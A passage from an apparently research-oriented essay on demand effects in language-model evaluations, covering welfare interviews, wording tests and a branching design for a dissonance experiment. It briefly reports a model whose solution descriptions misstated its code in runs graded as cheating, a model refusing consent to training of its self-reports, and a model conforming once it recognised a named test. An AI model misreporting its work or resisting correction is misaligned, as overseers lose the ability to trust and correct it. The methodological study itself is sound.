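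### How Anthropic words its welfare questions

Questions about a model's preferences and welfare are the hardest to word, because nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists all the opening questions from its welfare interviews. Another Claude model conducted about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions, varying its style and its follow-up questions. When a question concerned something Mythos 5.1 might dislike, Mythos 5.1 then rated its feelings about it from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

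Most of the questions begin "What's your view on" and suggest no answer, but many describe something the model lacks, as in "What's your view on having no legal rights or protections?" Several continue with "Is this something you'd want to be different?", which invites a complaint. Another question asks what the model would want purely for its own sake and adds that it's fine if the answer is nothing, which makes it easier for the model to report no wants.

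Anthropic measured the effect of leading questions by instructing some interviewers to lead in a positive direction and others in a negative one. Mythos 5.1's ratings differed by 0.69 points on average between the two. Its average in ordinary interviews was 4.41, where 4 is neutral. If both kinds of interviewer shift the ratings equally, a biased interviewer could move that average to about 4.1 or 4.8. All the recent models Anthropic lists for comparison have averages within that range, from 4.38 to 4.66. The ratings still suggest that Mythos 5.1 doesn't express strong distress, but "mildly positive" depends quite heavily on how the interviewer behaves.

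Other parts of the interview procedure can also affect the ratings. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of similar interviews with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 17 topics. The model's ratings were mildly negative in 43.2 per cent of answers, neutral in 20.9 per cent and mildly positive in 33.8 per cent, which works out at an average of about 3.9, slightly below neutral. Anthropic's September system card gives the same model an average of 4.43, slightly above neutral, from interviews with a different set of questions and a newer interviewer. The change of topics may account for much of the difference.

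In the April interviews, Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to suggest an improvement to its situation and to rate its feelings about that situation. If Anthropic asked the questions in the order it lists them, the request for an improvement came just before the rating. Naming something to fix may well lower the rating, and Anthropic could test this by asking for the rating first in half of the interviews.

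Anthropic ran a different set of interviews with versions of Mythos 5.1 saved during training, asking each question both by itself and as part of one long interview. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much earlier questions affect later answers.

### A neutral version and two suggestive ones

Anthropic came closest to a controlled test of wording when it asked models whether they would prefer a change meant to improve their own welfare, such as being able to end conversations, or a small benefit to a user, such as saving them a few hours. The neutral version asked only which the model preferred. Another version first said that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A third added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose its own welfare.

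| | Neutral | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% or 91% | 83% or 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(Anthropic gives both 83 and 91 per cent for Mythos Preview in the welfare-team version. The other two models suggest that 83 is right and that 91 belongs to the note about training.)

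Adding a sentence that says who is asking raised the rate at which Opus 4.6 chose welfare by 33 percentage points. The sentence gives no argument for choosing welfare, but it indicates what the person asking cares about, which makes it what Orne called a demand characteristic. Anthropic uses this version by default, so its main figures for these trades include any effect the sentence has. The models ranked in the same order in every version, so comparing models is safer than interpreting any single percentage.

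Mythos Preview also answered consistently when Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. It departed from its most common answer only 8 per cent of the time.

### The outside interviews by Eleos

Anthropic published an external welfare evaluation alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, conducted it. Eleos later conducted a larger evaluation of Mythos Preview, with 259 manual interviews and some automated tests. Eleos found Mythos Preview "significantly less suggestible than Opus 4" on topics related to AI welfare, though the published summary gives no figure.

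Pressure still had some effect. When Eleos asked Mythos Preview whether it was conscious, it said it was uncertain, but it usually gave a qualified "yes" when the interviewer pressed for a more definite answer. An evaluator's result would therefore depend on whether they recorded the first answer or the last.

Lower suggestibility makes answers more repeatable, but it doesn't make them true. Eleos also found that Mythos Preview's statements closely matched a section on Claude's nature in its constitution, the document Anthropic uses in training to describe how Claude should think and behave. A model that has learned a position thoroughly will maintain it under leading questions whether or not the position describes anything inside the model.

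Mythos 5.1 mentioned in 93.9 per cent of its responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Its predecessor, Opus 5, said 97 per cent of the time that its reports were unreliable because it couldn't introspect, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. These disclaimers are also self-reports, and they too may come from training. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 picked up its disclaimers from training data that discusses how training could invalidate such reports. When Anthropic showed a draft of this explanation to three instances of the model, all three objected.

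### Comparing what models say with what they do

Stated preferences are easier to check than feelings, because an evaluator can offer the model a choice and see what it picks. Eleos did this with Mythos Preview. The model was largely consistent in which tasks it said it preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, these statements only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but then didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

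Anthropic got a different result when it gave Mythos Preview pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Across 3,600 tasks, the model tended to choose the difficult ones. Eleos tested unfinished versions of the model and looked separately at harmless tasks, which may explain the difference. The wording of the question may matter too. When Anthropic asked which task was most helpful, the ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking from the standard question, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for its other rewordings.

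In another case, Eleos found that behaviour did match the report. One version of Mythos Preview described "corporate positivity-speak" as something it wrote only reluctantly. The model wrote it without protest when told to, but when Eleos said that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other everyday ones. The other tasks serve as a control because they came with the same remark about the user.

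*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a more demanding check. Models first stated their preferences, then moved around a virtual environment where they could act on them. The researchers added costs and rewards to see whether the models' decisions changed. A model that is only repeating its earlier statement has less reason to keep doing so when those costs increase.

Checks like these also matter for reports of misconduct. An automated grader marked some runs of Fable 5.2 as cheating. When peralice first looked through them, the grader seemed to be wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code contained slightly different numbers from the ones the model had described, which affected what the solutions did. OpenAI's confessions address this kind of failure, but only in a model trained to give them.

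### Why evaluators ask anyway

Eleos considers self-reports insufficient evidence of welfare. *Not a Self-Report* (Parker, 2026) cites a post about the Opus 4 evaluation in which Eleos explained why it had studied self-reports anyway. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Eleos's founder, Robert Long, argued that people could err in either direction, by exploiting systems that have feelings or by rushing to free systems that are then hard to control. Developers who waited for a perfect measure would have to guess in the meantime.

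Anthropic argues similarly and adds that self-reports agree to some extent with other evidence. In its tests of Mythos Preview, the emotional content of the model's answers about itself correlated with internal activity linked to the same emotions, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 depending on the emotion. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The agreement may also provide little evidence about the model itself, because the same internal activity appears when it writes about the emotions of a user or a fictional character. Anthropic calls such agreement modest evidence and says the reliability of self-reports remains highly uncertain.

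The evaluators have a stronger case for reports of rule-breaking, because a grader can compare a confession with the transcript, so training can reward accuracy. The same training would be risky for reports about welfare, because the grader would have no record to check them against. It could reward only the answers that seemed right to it, and the model would learn to give those. Mythos 5.1 also said in Anthropic's interviews that it would not consent to training that shapes its self-reports, which was its most consistent refusal.

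## Designs that separate the manipulation from the request

Lehr and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of the acknowledgement prompt in Pilot 12, where they continued each conversation both with and without it. But they had only about 20 conversations per condition, and their prompt combined a reminder, a hint and a request for a "yes". A better study would keep the paired continuations, add continuations that contain only part of the prompt, and collect enough conversations to detect a moderate effect.

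### The basic design

The design crosses three factors. The essay is favourable or unfavourable, the model has a choice or doesn't, and the acknowledgement prompt is present or absent. This gives the eight cells whose means make up the prompt effect. One conversation goes like this:

1. Send one of the four opening messages, picked at random, and let the model write its essay.
2. Copy the conversation at that point.
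3. In one copy, ask for the rating straight away.
4. In the other copy, send the acknowledgement prompt, let the model reply, and then ask for the rating in the same words.

As in Pilot 12, any peculiarity of the essay largely cancels out when the two ratings are compared. If the same version of the model continues both copies, nothing outside the transcript can differ either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game in which a model is told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained a secret choice of its own. When the researchers instead wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model later gave that option about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability.

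The model writes different essays in the choice and no-choice conversations, and branching after the essay doesn't remove that difference. A researcher can control for it by swapping the openings, so that an essay written after an offer of choice follows the order to write it, and vice versa. Cummins and colleagues found that ratings shift with an essay even when the model didn't write it, so the essay gap should remain after the swap, but the choice effect might disappear if it depends on the model having written the essay in that conversation. The swap is therefore better as an extra check than as the main comparison.

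### Follow-ups that contain only part of the prompt

The alternative wordings described earlier change which answer the question suggests. A researcher can also change whether the model replies, who writes the reply, and whether the claim about choice is true. Each version goes into a copy of the same conversation, so the researcher needs no new essays. The table shows how the choice interaction should change, compared with no follow-up, if only one feature of the prompt matters.

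| Follow-up | Only the reminder matters | Only the model's reply matters | Only the suggested answer matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, model says "yes" | grows | grows | grows |
| Placebo question | no change | no change | no change |
| Reminder that needs no reply | grows | no change | no change |
| Original prompt, "yes" written in | grows | grows | grows |
| Original prompt, "no" written in | grows | shrinks | grows |
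| False claim about the choice | unclear | shrinks if the model accepts it | shrinks |

The placebo is a question of the same length about something irrelevant, such as "Thank you. Would you agree that you just wrote your essay in English rather than in French? Please answer in no more than 10 words." It keeps the thanks, the invitation to agree, the probable "yes" and the word limit. If the choice interaction grows as much after this question as after the original, an extra exchange is enough to cause the increase and the mention of choice is irrelevant. The placebo shouldn't ask about the model's values, because Matyas and colleagues note that giving people a chance to affirm a core value reduces or removes the attitude change in these experiments, and a model might imitate that.

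A neutral reminder could read, "The first message in this conversation explained how the side of your essay would be settled." This is true in both conditions, so the wording can be identical. The reminder goes at the start of the message that asks for the rating, so the model doesn't reply to it separately. *Beyond Sycophancy* used a similar control in its persuasion experiments, where some trials reminded the model of its previous answer without adding an argument. If the neutral reminder strengthens the choice effect as much as the original prompt does, neither the model's "yes" nor the suggested answer is necessary for the increase. The reminder still shows that the researcher is interested in choice, so it can't rule out the possibility that the model guessed the hypothesis.

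A researcher can test the effect of the reply by using an API that accepts edited transcripts and randomly inserting either "Yes, I freely chose to" or "No, you told me which essay you needed" as the model's turn. The question is the same in both versions, so any difference in the later ratings comes from the reply. However, the model might treat inserted text differently from its own. Alternatively, the researcher can have the model answer the acknowledgement prompt 20 times from the same point in the conversation. Some conversations will produce both a "yes" and a "no", each in the model's own words and after the same essay. Chance differences of this kind can strongly affect later answers. In a test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the model's later preference matched its earlier chance choice in about 99 per cent of branches.

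A false acknowledgement prompt contradicts the opening message, for instance by asking a model that had a choice to agree that it had none. Many models will refuse to agree. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let each of fifteen models make a choice, then calmly attributed a different one to it. Nine of the models accepted the false version at most 1.5 per cent of the time. Models were much more compliant when the researchers described the choice correctly but pressed them, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4 per cent across thirteen models. When the models had given no reasons for their original choice, acceptance of the false version rose significantly in only four of the fifteen. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

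A model may be easier to mislead about its freedom to choose a position than about the position itself, because its essay shows which side it took but not whether it was free to take the other. If the model rejects the false claim and its ratings still move in the direction the claim implies, the researcher's suggestion is having an effect that can't be explained by the model's reply.

Finally, the researcher can send the original prompt after the rating, in the copy that had no follow-up, as a manipulation check. This also helps interpret the earlier replies. Suppose the essay gap is wider in conversations where the model says "yes". If this is equally true when the question comes last, then probably the "yes" didn't widen the gap and something in the essay explains both. Neither answer is evidence of a decision made before the model wrote the essay, because a model can report a choice that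 didn't exist at the time, as the guessing game showed.

### Whether the prompt reveals the hypothesis

A researcher can check how much the prompt reveals about the hypothesis by branching the conversation just before the rating and asking the model in that branch what the study is about. If 30 per cent of the guesses mention free choice or dissonance without the prompt and 70 per cent do with it, the prompt reveals the hypothesis. If the figure is 70 per cent in both cases, the opening message and the essay have already revealed the hypothesis, and the prompt adds little.

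*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) used a test like this in an audit of 576 published simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people. Six recent models read the instructions from each simulation and tried to infer its goal. They succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases, and in about the same share of the simulations concerned with opinion and attitude change. Older models, including GPT-4o, inferred the goal in 50.8 per cent of cases in a pilot review, but that review covered only 39 papers, so the increase may partly reflect a different mix of studies. The models were also asked to guess the goal, so these rates don't measure how often they would do so unprompted.

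A more direct test is to tell some copies of the model what the experiment is and see whether the effect grows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with five classic psychology experiments. In one, based on Asch's group pressure study, scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. Bose told the model either that this was a routine group task or that it was a replication of the Asch conformity experiment.

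OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the task was unnamed, but did so in 83.3 per cent of trials when it was named. When it conformed, its output identified the correct line and then stated that it was following the group. This is a very clear demand effect. But two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name, and naming a different experiment, on the reluctance to abandon a failing project after investing in it, had no effect even on gpt-oss-120B. A model that has learned a textbook result therefore doesn't always reproduce it, so researchers have to test for demand with the particular model and effect they are studying.

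The name may also have worked as an instruction, since "conformity" describes what to do. Bose suggests testing this by giving the model a wrong label, but hasn't tried it yet. In the essay experiment, one group of conversations could mention cognitive dissonance, another memory for text, and a third could have no label. If choice matters more only after the mention of dissonance, GPT-4o or its successors can produce the textbook pattern on request. That wouldn't prove that they do so without the label, but if the label made no difference, guessing the hypothesis would be a much less plausible explanation.

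Researchers can also try to disguise an experiment's purpose, though a disguise may change the task. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an experiment on whether friendships and enmities among three agents settle into the balanced patterns that a psychological theory predicts. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent when the agents had to infer who was friends with whom from conversation instead of reading a list. The researchers attribute the fall largely to the models no longer recognising the theory, but agents who have to infer the relationships also have less information to use in balancing them. A disguise that changes the essay experiment less would be to ask for ratings of ten politicians, with the subject of the essay somewhere in the middle.

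### Putting limits on demand in a model

The earlier method of adding explicit hints in each direction comes from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), which estimated limits averaging 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks with human participants. The result for gpt-oss-120B is enough reason not to assume a similar figure for models.

Applying the method to the prompt effect takes some care because the effect combines eight means. Suppose a hint such as "we expect high ratings" or "we expect low ratings" moves every mean by 0.1 points. Lowering the four means that count positively and raising the four that count negatively gives the lowest possible prompt effect, 0.8 below the original. Doing the reverse gives the highest, 0.8 above it. An effect of 0.4 would then have limits of −0.4 and 1.2, which are too wide to be useful.

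A hint about the hypothesis works better. One version says that the researchers expect the essay to influence the ratings more when the writer chose it, and the other says that they expect it to influence them less. The limits then depend on four choice interactions instead of eight means:

Lowest possible prompt effect = I(with prompt, hint "less") − I(without prompt, hint "more")

Highest possible prompt effect = I(with prompt, hint "more") − I(without prompt, hint "less")

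Here are some invented choice interactions.

| | Hint: choice matters more | No hint | Hint: choice matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Without prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without hints, the prompt effect is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The lower limit is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and the upper limit is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. In this example, stating the hypothesis outright raises the interaction by only 0.10, so a subtler hint in the acknowledgement prompt is unlikely to have raised it by 0.40. If the explicit hints had moved the interactions by 0.3 in each direction, the lower limit would have been −0.2, and demand could have accounted for the whole effect.

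In experiments with people, the researcher has to guess whether the explicit hints are as strong as those already in the procedure. A researcher testing a model can instead run mild, plain and blunt versions of the hint in separate branches and check whether the ratings still change between the plain and blunt versions.

The closest precedent for models is another of the reproductions in *The PIMMUR Principles*. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, meaning to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The researchers ran the simulation with that instruction, without it, and with the opposite instruction. On average, 56.1 per cent of the agents believed the fake news with the original instruction and 32.8 per cent without it. This is a blatant case, since the instruction describes the behaviour the study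 set out to observe, but it shows that the three-way comparison is practical.

A model may shift its answer after a hint without deferring to the researcher. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave small models hints on multiple-choice questions and named the source of each hint. Qwen and Gemma models moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt described the source as unreliable or malicious. Hints therefore measure a model's general suggestibility, which may exceed its wish, or its trained tendency, to satisfy the person asking. This possible overestimate is acceptable when setting an upper limit on demand. However, the models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less influenced by bad sources.

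The same paper found that a simple formula, called an exponential tilt, predicts much of the effect of a hint. In this formula, the hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer. If it triples the odds, an answer with a probability of 50 per cent rises to 75 per cent, while one at 2 per cent rises only to about 6. If ratings of politicians behave similarly, the same hint will move the mean more in a cell where the model is undecided than in one where it almost always answers 2. A hint of equal strength in every condition could then produce a choice interaction by itself. This is another reason to choose rating questions whose answers can move in both directions.

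### When the model denies the choice or refuses to answer

In some Pilot 12 conversations, GPT-4o denied that it had a choice, and any repetition of the study would have to deal with such denials. Discarding these conversations on the grounds that the manipulation failed would break the random assignment, because the remaining conversations would no longer be a fair sample of those that started.

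Suppose the prompt has no effect on the ratings. After 50 favourable essays written under choice, the mean rating without the prompt is 5.1. With the prompt, the model says "yes" after the 25 warmer essays, where the mean rating is 5.4, and denies the choice after the 25 lukewarm ones, where it is 4.8. A researcher who keeps only the "yes" conversations will wrongly conclude that the prompt raised the mean rating from 5.1 to 5.4.

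The main analysis should therefore include every conversation, grouped by the opening message and follow-up that the researcher assigned, whatever the model replied. This estimates the effect of sending the prompt. The written-in replies are better for estimating the effect of agreeing to it. Denials make the effect of sending the prompt harder to detect. If the prompt widens the essay gap under choice by 0.4 points when the model agrees and not at all when it doesn't, and the model agrees half the time, the average widening is 0.2 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many conversations.

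Branching also lets the researcher take only the conversations where the model agreed and compare each rating with the one from the copy that had no prompt. In the example, both means would be about 5.4, and the false effect would disappear. The result applies only to the kind of essay that leads to agreement, which may differ between the choice and no-choice conditions.

Refusals to give a rating are worse, because they leave no number to analyse. Lehr and colleagues discarded and reran the rare conversations on the website in which GPT-4o refused part of the task. That does little harm if refusals are rare and equally common in every condition, but often they aren't. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups. With realistic groups, the model refused 14.4 per cent of the time when the task was unnamed and 23.8 per cent when it was named. Adding one sentence that gave the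 model an agreeable or disagreeable personality cut the 23.8 per cent to about 2 per cent. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding and the average division of points as secondary, because refusals filter the answers differently in each condition.

A researcher can bound the effect of missing ratings by filling them in with the lowest and then the highest possible values. If 2 per cent of the ratings in a cell are missing, its mean on a 7-point scale is uncertain by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. Over eight cells this adds up to 0.96, so the possible prompt effects span almost a full point. The actual effect of the missing ratings will usually be smaller than this worst case, but the refusal rate for every cell still belongs next to the ratings. Refusals can also be miscounted. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the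 model used curly ones.

### Model versions, scores and wordings

The researcher should use a dated version of the model through an API, or a model with public weights, which anyone can keep and rerun even after the developer withdraws its other products. The conversations should run in blocks, each with one conversation from each of the four essay-by-choice cells in random order, and the researcher should finish one block before starting the next. If the model or its hidden instructions change during the study, the change will then affect all the conditions about equally. Lehr and colleagues ran their conversations in blocks this way by hand.

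A preregistered plan should contain the exact prompts, the number of conversations, the rating question, and the rules for handling denials, refusals, and answers whose words and numbers disagree. It should also name the prompt effect as the main result, because a study with six follow-ups and four questions offers dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. A plan may still need to change. Bose planned to summarise each experiment in a single score, but dropped the score after seeing that it hid the differences between experiments, and reported the change. Readers can judge this change only because the original plan was fixed and public.

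Results should be in points on the original scale, because scores standardised within each run, like those of Pilots 10 and 11, are hard to compare.

The study also needs several wordings of the acknowledgement prompt and, ideally, of the opening messages. According to Bose, Pagliaro measured eleven biases in eight models and found that for most of them the uncertainty from how the prompt was worded was larger than the statistical uncertainty. The analysis should treat the wordings as a random factor, that is, as a sample of all the ways to ask.

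*The PIMMUR Principles* describes a useful check for sensitivity to wording. The researchers rephrased their prompts without changing the meaning, altering about as many words as their real change to the instructions had. The difference in belief in the fake news was still 16.1 percentage points, down from 23.3 with the original wording. In the essay experiment, a researcher could reword the offer of choice without changing its meaning, altering about as many words as distinguish it from the order. If the rewording moves the ratings as much as the order does, the "choice effect" may only be sensitivity to phrasing.

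### How many conversations the study needs

The usual aim is a study with 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as the researcher assumes. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If all eight cells contain separate conversations, the standard error of the prompt effect is s√(8/n), and so

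n = 8s² × 2.8² / P²

For a prompt effect P of 0.4 points and a standard deviation s of 0.5, this gives 8 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98 conversations per cell, or 784 in all. An s of 0.5 is realistic for GPT-4o, whose ratings in the pilots mostly had standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6 within a cell.

Branching reduces the number because the two ratings from one conversation share an essay. If r is the correlation between them within a cell, then

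n = 8s²(1 − r) × 2.8² / P²

where n is now the number of conversations in each of the four essay-by-choice cells.

| Correlation between branches | Conversations per essay-by-choice cell | Essays in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 392 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 196 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 100 |

If the correlation is 0.5, 196 essays give the same statistical power as 784. The actual correlation is unknown, but anyone could estimate it from Pilot 12's posted data. The same 49 conversations per cell are enough to detect a difference of 0.4 between any two follow-ups, such as the original prompt and the placebo, if every essay branches into both and the correlation is similar.

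These figures apply to a single wording. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the true prompt effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.3. To draw a conclusion about acknowledgement prompts in general, a researcher with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 415 conversations per cell with five wordings, 88 with ten, or 63 with twenty. With four wordings or fewer, no number of conversations would be enough. (The formula is slightly optimistic when there are few wordings, because it takes their spread as known.)

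Some of the remaining noise comes from the model picking its answer partly at random, and a researcher can remove it without writing more essays. *Beyond Sycophancy* read the probability that a model gave to each digit from 1 to 7, instead of recording only the digit it picked. The mean rating is then

1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 7 × P(7)

where P(1) is the probability of answering 1, and so on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers took 20 answers per question instead. The method needs a model that answers with a single digit straight away, which would rule out ratings such as 3.5 and the explanations that GPT-4o gave along with its numbers.

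### What the model's internal activity could add

All these designs use only the ratings to infer how the acknowledgement prompt affects them. With an open model, a researcher can also examine the internal activity that produces the ratings. For example, the researcher could collect unrelated conversations in which the user does or doesn't reveal a preferred answer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds using only the model's activity. The researcher would then run the probe on the activity just before the model rates the politician. If the acknowledgement prompt raises the probe's signal and the placebo doesn't, the model is detecting a hint about what the researcher wants. A second probe could test for a representation of having had a choice.

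A probe can mislead because the words "highly positive" may trigger it whether or not the model uses the information. Steering, which adds or removes the pattern of activity while the model runs, is a stronger test. If removing the pattern for the user's preference eliminates the prompt effect, and removing an unrelated pattern of the same size doesn't, the effect depends on that preference. Bose cites research that steered models' awareness of being tested, and other research in which removing the activity behind refusals revealed preferences that the refusals had hidden. Removing that activity might also recover some of the ratings that GPT-4o's successors decline to give.

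With an open model, a researcher can also separate the effect of the question from the effect of the reply without inventing a reply. The model answers the acknowledgement prompt as usual, and the researcher then blocks all later computation from using that answer while leaving the question accessible. If the choice interaction still grows, the model's "yes" isn't the cause. The main risk is that the block disturbs the model in other ways, so the placebo conversations need the same block.
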